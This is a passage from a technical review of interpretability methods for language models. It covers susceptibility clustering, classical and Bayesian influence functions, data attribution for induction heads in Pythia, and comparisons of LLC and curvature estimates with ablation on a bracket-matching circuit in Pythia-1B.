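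The search found 510 clusters, which group tokens rather than the model's 32 components. Some separate different uses of the same symbol, so an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. Others group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". Gordon and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described over 90 per cent of the examples. About half of the clusters match a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

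The clusters are still fairly tied to particular tokens. Their average entropy, a measure of variety, is 1.23, equivalent to only two or three equally common tokens per cluster. Each token can also belong to only one cluster, the same restriction that limited Quanta Discovery from Gradients.

To test whether the shape of the loss matters, the researchers replaced the SGLD samples with random noise around the checkpoint, which ignores the loss. The search still found 288 clusters, more than half as many as with SGLD, but opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. PC1's share of the variance also rose from 71 to 87 per cent, so the noise made the components harder to distinguish. These changes show that the shape of the loss helps. Testing an untrained copy of the network would also be useful, because some clusters may reflect little more than which tokens are the same.

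### Larger Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues then computed susceptibilities for the same data in five larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 510 clusters had conductance well below 1 in all five, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. Tokens that get similar responses in the smallest model therefore tend to get similar responses in the larger ones. Since all the models learned from the same data, this may reflect the text more than any shared mechanism.

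A new search in each larger model found only 241 to 358 clusters, most of which repeated patterns from the smallest model. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method probably misses many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder as models gain parameters, that distances become noisier when each token has hundreds of susceptibilities, and that responses to more modes make the clusters harder to separate.

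### Sampled responses and real training

A susceptibility describes how an average over nearby parameter settings would change if the data shifted, not how the network would respond to further training on the shifted data. Truong (2026) points out this difference in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* and measures the response to further training directly, though for a change to the optimiser rather than the data. Truong took checkpoints of small transformers learning modular addition, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and compared the test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint with that of an otherwise identical run. Repeated continuations from one checkpoint gave similar responses, with a reliability of 0.93.

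Truong found that fifteen measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients helped predict its response relative to other checkpoints of the same run. But when Truong used distances between these measurements to match checkpoints from different runs, the apparent improvement was no larger than what a placebo often produced. Truong didn't test susceptibilities, but any method that clusters by distance could have the same problem, because measurements can contain the relevant information without placing similar cases close together.

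In at least one case, researchers have used susceptibilities to predict correctly whether a change in the training data would speed up or slow learning. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. They measured responses at the squares that had to be occupied to complete the path, and predicted that sparser grids would make connectivity easier to learn. When they retrained the model, a larger share of sparse grids sped up learning and a larger share of dense grids slowed it. In a second network, which simulated colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network began to handle collisions.

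In these experiments φ was always the loss on some dataset, with no component singled out. This was also true for the 9-billion-parameter reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, where φ was the loss on parts of a benchmark. Published work that groups heads by their susceptibilities is still largely limited to the two-layer transformer, although *Patterning* also uses the responses of individual components to choose training data that would change those components.

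## Tracing components to the training examples that built them

A susceptibility measures how a component responds to a small shift in the data. When the shift gives one training example slightly more weight, researchers call the response that example's influence. Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how far one observation moves an estimate. Machine learning researchers mostly use them to find the training examples behind a model's outputs, but the same mathematics can find the examples behind a component.

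### Giving one example more weight

Suppose training has reached a minimum w* of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Adding ε times the loss on example z moves the minimum slightly. The gradients must cancel again at the new minimum, so to a first approximation

H Δw + ε∇ℓ_z = 0, which gives Δw = −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ_z

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at w*. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the influence of z is the rate at which φ changes with ε:

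influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z.

If φ is the loss on another example, a negative influence means that z helps reduce that loss. Setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of removing z from the n training examples and retraining to convergence (leave-one-out retraining).

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain each direction. Suppose that in the four-weight model half the targets of each type are 1.1 and the other half 0.9, so that both products still end at 1. Extra weight ε on a type A example with target 1.1 raises the output on type A by 0.11ε. The same weight on a type B example with that target raises the output on type B by 1.0ε, nine times as much, because there are fewer type B examples to counteract it. Neither change affects the output on the other type, so in this model each example influences only its own component.

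Strictly, though, H has no inverse here, because the loss is flat in the direction that raises a and lowers b, so the formula divides by zero. Large networks have many such directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to adding a penalty (γ/2)|w − w*|² that keeps the weights near the checkpoint, but it also changes the computed effects. With γ = 0.2, the two effects above become 0.10ε and 0.5ε, which nearly halves the advantage of the rarer type.

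Researchers also have to approximate H, because it is far too large to compute. A common choice is EK-FAC, which uses the same directions as K-FAC, the method Merullo and colleagues applied to memorisation, but measures the curvature along each direction more accurately.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises further objections. Developers rarely train networks to a minimum, the usual fixes shift the estimate away from leave-one-out retraining, and removing examples one at a time can miss the effect of a group. To test whether the method works anyway, the researchers chose sentences with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive ("The boy hurt himself") or a particular fact. They trained one GPT-2-style model on data that included these sentences and another on the same data with all of them removed, to confirm that the property was learned from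 them. Then they checked whether these sentences had high influence scores in the first model. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian version of influence avoids the inverse Hessian by using samples of nearby parameter settings:

influence(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_z, φ).

This has the same form as a susceptibility, and the same SGLD sampler can estimate it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, show how it relates to the classical formula. If the loss is close to quadratic around a minimum, the samples follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹. Treating ℓ_z and φ as straight lines then gives

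−Cov(ℓ_z, φ) ≈ −∇φᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z,

which is the damped classical influence. The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint does the job of the damping.

The next term in the approximation depends on how ℓ_z and φ curve, and it can matter a lot for identifying components. If all the targets in the four-weight model equal 1, every gradient is zero at the end of training, so every classical influence is zero too. This is correct for retraining, because removing one of many identical examples would not change the final weights. The Bayesian influence between two type A examples is still negative, because moving a or b raises both losses, while the influence between a type A and a type B example is zero. Bayesian influence therefore identifies examples that depend on the same weights, even when removing any one of them would not change the result of retraining.

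Kreer and colleagues compared both versions with real retraining. They trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and measured how well each version predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian version roughly matched EK-FAC, and did slightly better when the set of examples under study was small. But when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the Bayesian version did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling around a language model's weights.

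### The data behind an induction head

The choice of φ affects which examples an influence method finds. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that using the loss on a test example tends to retrieve training examples that share its general subject matter, whereas measuring a specific concept finds examples of that concept more directly. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, went further and measured what a single component does. Their formula is

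influence(z, component) = −∇fᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

where f scores the component's function, and the gradients and the approximate Hessian Ĥ cover only the component's own weights. A positive value means that z strengthens the component.

For an induction head, the input is a repeated block of random tokens. The score f is how much the head itself adds, at each position, to the prediction of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention to the preceding token, and the calculation covers only the weights that control where the head attends.

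The method relies on several approximations. It estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. It treats the weights that control attention as one block and each of the two matrices that carry information as its own block, then adds the three results. It also leaves out indirect effects. For instance, a training example can help an induction head by training the previous-token head that the induction head relies on, but the induction head's score doesn't count this.

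Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved frequent checkpoints. For each model, they scored the influence of every training sequence from the period when its induction heads formed, about 0.8 to 1.2 million sequences. Highly repetitive text scored highest: XML files that repeat the same block of encoded data, computer code, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10 per cent of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. When they scored data for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top examples included lists of similar words and tables of monthly figures, which repeat a format more than exact tokens. They didn't retrain these larger models to check that the examples mattered.

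The three strongest induction heads in the 14-million-parameter model shared many high-influence examples with each other and far fewer with three other heads. Chen and colleagues also scored the top 100,000 examples for one induction head on every head in the model. The scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most others. Researchers can therefore use shared examples to group heads with the same function, but not to identify which examples made one induction head rather than another.

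### Removing and adding the influential examples

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the models with the same random seeds and data order. In some runs they ignored the gradients from the highest-scoring examples, usually about a tenth of the sequences in the period, and in others they inserted extra copies of those examples. Removing the examples consistently weakened or delayed the induction heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random examples had little effect.

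Almost any repetitive text might help induction, so random text is a weak control. For a stricter control, the researchers inserted text that matched the chosen examples in its repeated two- and three-token sequences, its variety and its source. The chosen examples still worked better than this matched text, and better than examples selected by a simpler score based only on where the head attends, not what it copies.

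The most precise effect sizes come from synthetic data. The researchers gave 2,000 high-influence examples to another language model, which described their structure and wrote programs to generate similar text. They inserted this text while the induction heads were forming. The table shows the head's attention to the correct position at the end of that period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Ordinary training | With synthetic data | Relative change |
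|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

All four rows use patterns from the smallest model's data. Patterns from the largest model's own data raised that model's score by only 2.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same kinds of structure drive induction at every size they tested, although the smaller model's examples may have produced better templates.

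These interventions changed how fast the heads formed much more than how strong they became. The scores ended at similar levels with or without the chosen examples. The induction score rose even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the 14-million-parameter model's formation period. Similarly, in the four-weight model, giving type A examples 10 per cent more weight brings the half-way point of ab forward from t = 2.55 to 2.32, but the product still ends at 1. High-influence examples can speed up a component's formation without being its only source, and many ordinary examples could have built the same head more slowly.

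In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but accept that something else could contribute to both. The model might also learn other ways to use context from repetitive text, so changing the data is a less specific test than ablating the heads.

Individual heads were harder to steer in the larger model. In the 14-million-parameter model, the intervention changed heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, so measuring only that head would have overstated the effect on induction as a whole.

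### Why influence can change during training

An example that helps to build one component may get in the way of the next. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the Bayesian formula to predict when this should happen. Suppose a Bayesian learner is moving between two solutions, or phases, U and V, and gives U a probability of π and V a probability of 1 − π. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two examples' losses into the average covariance within each phase and the covariance of the phase averages:

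Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = π Cov_U(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + (1 − π) Cov_V(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) + π(1 − π) dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the average loss on example i in phase U minus its average loss in phase V. Influence is the negative of this sum.

The last term is zero when the learner is entirely in one phase and largest when π is one half. It is also larger for examples whose losses differ more between the phases. Suppose the move from U to V lowers the loss on i by 0.4 and on j by 0.2, and the covariance within each phase is −0.01. Before and after the transition, the influence is +0.01, so i slightly harms j. Halfway through, the covariance is −0.01 + ¼ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the influence is −0.01 and i helps j. If the transition had lowered the loss on one example and raised it on the other, the same term would have made i more harmful. Influence can also change permanently if the covariances within the two phases differ.

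Like the theory behind the LLC, this derivation describes a Bayesian learner. Lee and colleagues call the link to gradient descent the main gap in their theory. The sampler also stays near a single setting of the weights, so it can detect the last term only if both phases are near that setting.

### A hierarchy of animals and plants

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a dataset from Saxe and colleagues' work on semantic development. The dataset lists which of 15 features each of eight objects has, and the objects include a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. A two-layer linear network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

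The dog's influence on the sparrow changed sign during training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog became harmful. The harm peaked at about the point where the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split.

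The researchers then retrained the network without the dog and compared the other objects' losses throughout training. The differences followed a pattern similar to the Bayesian influence. This match is partly due to the researchers' choice of sampler settings, since they tried many and displayed the ones that agreed best with the retraining. But a separate calculation, which used the equations of linear networks and no sampling, gave the same pattern. That calculation doesn't involve two competing phases, so the reversals by themselves can't confirm the Bayesian explanation.

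To test the timing, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning about the cat. Removing it around epoch 6,000, when the dog's estimated influence on the cat was most harmful, helped the most. The most sensitive period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected for a broader distinction. They added up the changes in loss only during the 100 epochs, so the experiment shows when the dog mattered but not whether removing it briefly had lasting effects.

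### Timing in language models

In Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues measured influence between classes of tokens, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that complete a repeated sequence. They used correlations instead of covariances so that tokens with highly variable losses wouldn't dominate. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere, as the model learned to tell them apart. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence began to help one another more around step 128. This effect grew until about step 30,000 and then declined.

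The public checkpoints were too far apart to show precisely when induction heads formed, so the researchers trained another copy and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between repeated tokens strengthened suddenly, just after the induction heads' attention scores began to rise. Tokens in the first halves showed no such change. Changes in influence can therefore reveal that a component has formed without measuring any head, although here the researchers had designed the test sequences with induction in mind.

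Another experiment tested how the timing of extra training on induction affects when induction heads form. A 3-million-parameter transformer was trained several times from the same initial weights and with the same data order, with the loss on induction tokens multiplied by four during one 500-step window in each run. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 brought this forward to as early as step 5,000. Extra weight within the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference to when they formed. During the windows that made the heads form earlier, the estimated influence between induction tokens was falling quickly, which means that training on some induction tokens was increasingly helping the model predict others.

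Because the comparison run did not upweight any tokens, it does not rule out the possibility that quadrupling the loss on any common class of tokens disrupts early training. A run that upweighted other tokens in the same windows would test whether the disruption is specific to induction data.

Chen and colleagues found that high-influence examples were spread evenly through the data, and that examples from earlier or later parts of the corpus worked well when swapped into the same 100 training steps. This experiment changed where the examples came from but not when the model trained on them, so it didn't test whether timing matters. Lee and colleagues did vary timing, by changing when examples received extra weight in training. Repetitive text from any part of the corpus may work equally well, provided it arrives when the model can use it.

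Reversals also create a problem for methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's effects over many checkpoints. An example that first helps and later harms could get a total near zero even if it played a large part in forming a component. Lee and colleagues note that the total may still be a fair estimate of the example's overall effect.

### A new model or the same run

Biderman and colleagues distinguish between reshuffled retraining and the actual run. "What would have happened without this example?" can therefore mean either how a new model would turn out if trained without it from new random weights, or how this model would have turned out without it if all the randomness had stayed the same.

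*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the question about new models as one about a distribution. Training many times on the same data produces a range of models, and removing an example shifts that range. This shift is usually tiny compared with the differences between runs, which is why estimates often fail to match a single leave-one-out experiment. Removing an example can also change the spread of the models' predictions without changing their average. In a small regression task, the example that most changed the range of predictions was not the one that most changed their average.

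For the actual run, researchers can follow an example's effect through every training step, a method known as unrolled differentiation. Let r be the rate at which the weights change as the example's weight is reduced. Each step updates it by

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + ηgₜ

where Hₜ is the Hessian for that step's batch and gₜ is the example's share of the batch gradient, or zero if the example isn't in the batch. Where the loss curves upwards, later steps shrink the effect. Where it curves downwards, they magnify it. In the four-weight model, the curvature for raising a and b together is negative until ab reaches one third, so an early example's effect grows while the pair is forming and fades afterwards. Along flat directions the effect persists.

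Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, after long training, this result becomes the classical influence plus a part along the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. Their assumptions include a shrinking learning rate and convergence to a minimum. In their regression experiment, the flat part barely affected the model's predictions, and the two methods' estimates reached a correlation of about 90 per cent. The flat part could matter more when measuring a component. In the four-weight model, for example, a can rise as b falls without changing the output, which would still change a measurement of a alone.

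In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the effect of training data on a specific run by differentiating through the whole training process. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the method's predictions of what happens when data is removed as nearly perfect. The method requires a forward and backward pass through training for every behaviour of interest. For one test image, this took three to five times as much computation as training the image classifier.

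Chen and colleagues' scores use gradients and curvature near the time a head forms, without following each example's effects through the run, so they fit neither meaning exactly. Chen and colleagues' retraining experiments and Lee and colleagues' timed experiments do hold the run fixed, so both can show which data sped up the formation of a particular model's induction heads. To learn what would happen in new models, researchers would have to repeat the interventions with many seeds and data orders. They would also have to identify the head by its function each time, because the head that performs induction in one run may do something else in the next.

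## Do these methods find the same components as interventions and sparse autoencoders?

Circuit discovery produces a set of heads and MLPs, and a sparse autoencoder produces directions in the activations. The refined LLC gives each head a number at each checkpoint, and susceptibility clustering sorts tokens into groups. These outputs are too different to compare directly, so researchers compare them indirectly, for example by checking whether two methods rank the same heads similarly or whether the tokens in a cluster also activate a particular feature.

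### What a fair test needs

Suppose researchers find that heads with high refined LLCs also have large ablation effects. This supports the method only if they identified the important heads without looking at the LLCs. Otherwise, the LLCs may have influenced which heads they examined and how they labelled them.

Comparisons across checkpoints also need to control for network-wide trends. The loss falls and the weights change size throughout training, so many unrelated measurements rise or fall together. If a head's curvature tracks other heads' ablation effects as closely as its own, the match is not evidence about that head in particular.

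Finally, the researcher needs to test the mechanism on inputs that weren't used to find it. New inputs of the same kind help rule out a chance result, and inputs of a different kind show how widely the result holds.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, designed a test that meets most of these requirements. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), and scored its predictions of the closing brackets. A simple algorithm can solve the task by keeping a list of open brackets, called a stack, and closing the most recent one. The model had only partly learned to do this. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed.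 Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, so it has 144 components to test. The researchers set each one's output to zero in turn. They then took an ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80 per cent of the original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. Using attention patterns, patching and probes (simple models trained to read a quantity from the activations), they assigned roles to 26 components. The first layer's heads and MLP encode the current bracket, and eight components in the next five layers update the stack. Five later heads identify which type of bracket needs closing, one MLP turns this into a closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the prediction.

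Tests on new strings supported this account. When the researchers removed the directions that represent the stack from the eight components that update it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. In another test, in 24 components they kept only the directions with a known role, which preserved 76 per cent of the model's preference for the right bracket. The other components ran normally, so this doesn't show that the circuit is sufficient on its own.

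The researchers found the circuit without using geometry, so it is an independent standard. But the 26 components describe the finished model, and some roles moved between heads during training. For example, among three heads in the eighth layer, a different one mattered most at step 1,000, at step 3,000 and at the end.

### Ranking components by curvature and by ablation

Ji and colleagues measured a component's geometry by moving its weights slightly and recording how much the model's predictions differed from the checkpoint's original predictions. Because they used those predictions as the reference instead of the right answers, the checkpoint is an exact minimum of the measured difference. This avoids the negative estimates that Cai found where the loss has a slope.

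The simplest summary is the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature over all of a component's parameter directions. If the loss is quadratic, an LLC estimate instead equals

½ Σ sμ / (1 + sμ)

where μ is the curvature in one direction and s is nβ/γ, the strength with which the sampler avoids high losses divided by the strength of its pull towards the checkpoint. When s is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When s is large, each direction with a curvature well above 1/s adds about ½, so the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions.

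At the final checkpoint, with s set to 10, the LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The comparison with ablation therefore tested total curvature, not a count. The LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of zeroing each component. Part of this agreement may come from size, since each MLP in this model has 16 times as many weights as a head. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the MLPs alone.

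On brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and was −0.18 among the heads. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text. But part of the mechanism carries over, because removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on the natural brackets from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. The correlation was still only 0.19 when the researchers reduced each component's output by just 1 per cent, so the severity of the ablation doesn't explain the weak result. They point out that an ablation changes a component's output in one direction, while the curvature estimate averages over every direction in which the component's weights could move.

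The correlations also depend on the units. Ji and colleagues measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for every weight, the correlation with ablation in Pythia-1B rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural ones. This doesn't settle which units are better. The four-weight model computes the same function with a = 2 and b = 0.5 as with both at 1, and only relative units give both versions the same curvature. If the units were chosen after seeing the ablation results, the comparison would no longer be an independent test.

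A correlation across all 144 components also doesn't mean that curvature can pick out the circuit. At the final checkpoint, the 16 heads in the circuit had Fisher traces between 0.037 and 0.081, and five heads chosen at random from outside it had traces between 0.035 and 0.065. These ranges overlap too much for an analyst to tell from the traces alone which heads match brackets.

### Tracking changes during training

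Ji and colleagues repeated the measurements at all 154 public checkpoints, six of which they used only to choose settings. For each component, they correlated the changes in its geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with the changes in its ablation effect. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. To test how much of the correlation was specific to the component, they replaced its ablation record with either the median over all components or the record of another component chosen at random.

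| Measure of geometry | Component's own ablation | Model-wide median | Another component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the model-wide median almost as well as it follows the component's own record, so a trend shared by the whole model accounts for much of the 0.51 correlation. This comparison slightly understates the component-specific match, because a median over 144 components is less noisy than any one record. For 82 per cent of components, the Fisher trace matched the component's own record more closely than it typically matched other components' records. Even so, without the control, the 0.51 correlation would have looked like good evidence that curvature tracks each component's role.

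The trace can also change when the component does not. The researchers divided each change in the trace among its sources by building hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next. A component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change. Late in training the traces rose, typically because the component's inputs from earlier layers had changed, while changes to its own weights would have lowered its trace. A refined LLC could behave the same way, since it also depends on the rest of the network. A turning point in a head's curve might therefore reflect a change elsewhere in the network.

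The gain Fisher measures something narrower, the curvature at g = 0 of the change in predictions when a component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. It correlates at 0.97 with the component's own ablation record and hardly at all with the others. However, setting g to −0.05 is a 5 per cent ablation and setting it to −1 is a complete one, so the high correlation mainly shows that small ablations predict large ones. That is useful, but it isn't independent evidence that function can be read from the geometry of the weights. Adjusting for the gain Fisher reduced the correlation between the Fisher trace and ablation from 0.51 to 0.07.

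The count of constrained directions is closest to what the LLC is supposed to measure. With s at one million, changes in this count correlated with changes in ablation effects at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The contrast also held among heads alone and among MLPs alone. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component's effect grows mostly along directions that the data already constrain. The four-weight model has the same pattern. Between t = 2.55 and the end of training, a remains one constrained direction while the product ab doubles from 0.5 to 1. The effect of removing a, measured as half the average squared change in output, quadruples from 0.11 to 0.45.

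The number of directions was also not well defined, because the curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gap between large and small values. Raising s tenfold roughly quadrupled the count. The theoretical LLC avoids this problem by taking a limit, but an estimate has to stop short of that limit.

The researchers measured 33 components again on an independent set of bracket strings and got nearly the same results. For these components, the correlation for the Fisher trace was 0.55 on both sets. The findings are therefore reliable for synthetic brackets in this model, but the weaker results on natural text suggest that they may not hold for other tasks.

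### Heads that back each other up

Two components that can each do the same job are a problem for ablation, and local geometry can miss them too. Ji and colleagues give the example

f = a + b − ab, with a = b = 1.

Setting either weight, a or b, to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. When only one weight varies, the output doesn't change, so each weight has an LLC of 0. When both vary, the squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², and the joint LLC is ½. An analyst therefore has to test the two weights together to detect their effect, whether using ablation or the LLC.

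The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B behaved a little like this. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the score difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one by 2.80, but the effects of removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, these figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so most of the redundancy had gone.

Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing them all. Estimating the LLC jointly did not solve this problem. At the final checkpoint, the joint estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate ones, which indicates that the heads share some constraints. At step 32,000, the gap was only 2.1 per cent and within the sampling error, even though ablation showed that the heads were most redundant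 then, and much more so than at the end of training. A method that scores heads one at a time would miss this group, and a small joint estimate could easily miss it too.

The researchers also used higher derivatives of the predictions to look for interactions between pairs of components. The derivatives correlated only weakly with the part of the effect of ablating both components that their separate effects don't explain. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for matched pairs outside it.

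They found a closer match inside one of the later heads that read the bracket type. They moved its weights at random, recorded the changes in its output, and kept only the part of each change that lay in the three directions that distinguish the closing brackets. On synthetic brackets, this part alone changed predictions 67 per cent as much as the full movement did, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for 94 random directions. On natural text it changed them 5 per cent as much. Weight movements and interventions therefore agree on what this head does, at least for synthetic brackets.

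### How far the sampler moves the weights

The LLC describes the loss close to a checkpoint, but the usual sampler, SGLD, can move far from it. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD with the standard settings of a widely used software library on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, it had typically moved each weight by 3 to 7 times the weights' usual size. One of their conditions for counting a sample as local was that the predictions changed by no more than 0.02 nats. None of the 48 runs at any setting ended within this limit, and the typical change was between 1.6 and 3.5 nats.

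Random noise caused most of the movement. With a step size of 0.00001, noise alone shifts each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, which is several times a typical weight in this model. A much stronger pull towards the checkpoint keeps the samples local, but then the loss has almost no effect on where the sampler goes. The researchers therefore drew small random movements directly, discarded any that changed the predictions too much, and calculated the curvature separately.

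Large movements during sampling can make an LLC curve misleading. In a separate set of runs with weaker settings, sampling over the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats. Guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens gives 10.8. If sampling raises every checkpoint to about the same high loss, subtracting each checkpoint's own loss produces a curve that rises simply because the model is improving. The whole-model estimates correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the loss, though much more weakly after step 2,000. Whole-model estimates for other Pythia models, such as those that Urdshals and colleagues compared with compression, should be checked for this effect.

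LLC estimates from distant samples can still contain information. In Pythia-1B, they partly tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the latest unclosed bracket (adjusted correlation 0.46), and did so better than any local measure. But the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the general trend but not the timing of individual changes. When the samples stayed local, the loss was so close to quadratic that higher-order terms typically changed the LLC estimate by less than 0.1 per cent. Local estimates in this model therefore gave almost no information beyond curvature. The higher-order terms did correlate with the distant estimates, but they mostly followed a trend that all the components shared.

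These results don't overturn the earlier work on small models. Wang and colleagues used a localisation strength of 200, which would hold each weight to within about 1/√200 = 0.07 of its checkpoint value where the loss is flat. Whether that is a small movement depends on the size of the weights. Even if the sampler moved too far from the checkpoint, the curves it produced still match the types of head, but the explanation that they match because they measure the local geometry becomes doubtful. The same applies to susceptibilities, which use the same sampler. Gordon and colleagues' control, which replaced SGLD with pure noise, showed that the shape of the loss matters in Pythia-14M, but not that the samples stayed close to the checkpoint.

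### Refined LLCs against Hessians and ablations

Wang and colleagues compared refined LLCs with simpler measurements in their two-layer transformer. To classify the heads independently of the LLCs, they replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples. They then sorted these predictions into patterns, such as induction, closing brackets and common sequences. Bracket patterns explained 98 per cent of the predictions for one bracket head but only 23 per cent for another, where the researchers relied on reading further examples by hand.

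The LLC curves matched these types, but the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, because standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. As a better test, they assigned each head in three further training runs to the nearest cluster from the first run. This mostly gave the right types, even though different heads had taken on each role and some runs had only one induction head. There were a few errors, such as a previous-token head in one run that was assigned to the current-token group. The transfer between runs is strong evidence that heads of the same type have similar histories, at least in this architecture.

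The trace of the Hessian for each head was less clear. It distinguished the previous-token and current-token heads in the first layer, but its curves were noisy, and one of the two induction heads in the second layer fit equally well with the multigram heads. For the whole model, the trace changed at two of the boundaries between training stages but not at the one between LM2 and LM3. The trace of the Fisher information looked similar but noisier. The rank of the Hessian should in theory be closer to the LLC, but two estimation methods gave different curves, and the researchers consider that result inconclusive.

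The formula for a quadratic loss shows how an LLC estimate and a Hessian trace can differ. With Wang and colleagues' settings, s is 30/200, or 0.15. A single direction with a curvature of 5,000 adds 5,000 to the trace but only 0.5 to the LLC estimate. A thousand directions, each with a curvature of 5, also add 5,000 to the trace, but they add 214 to the LLC estimate. A few very steep directions can therefore dominate the trace, which may be why it was less stable. Because both measures depend on the same curvature, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with an intervention.

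Ablation was a closer competitor. The researchers set each head's output to zero, replaced it with its average, or replaced it with the output from another input, and recorded how much the loss rose. Each method produced curves that distinguished several types of head:

| Heads | Ablation curves | Refined LLC curves |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Distinct | Distinct |
| Induction head 1:7 | Distinct | Distinct |
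| Induction head 1:6 | Less distinct | Distinct |
| Current-token head 0:5 | Distinct, mainly with outputs from other inputs | More distinct |
| Multigram head 0:0 | Very distinct for most of training | Closer to the other multigram heads |

Ablation and the LLC curve gave different results for head 0:0, but neither result is wrong, because the head's role changed during training. At step 8,500 its attention was spread over the spaces in the preceding text, and only later did it become an ordinary multigram head. Ablation showed more clearly that the head was unusual early on, while the LLC curve better indicated its final type.

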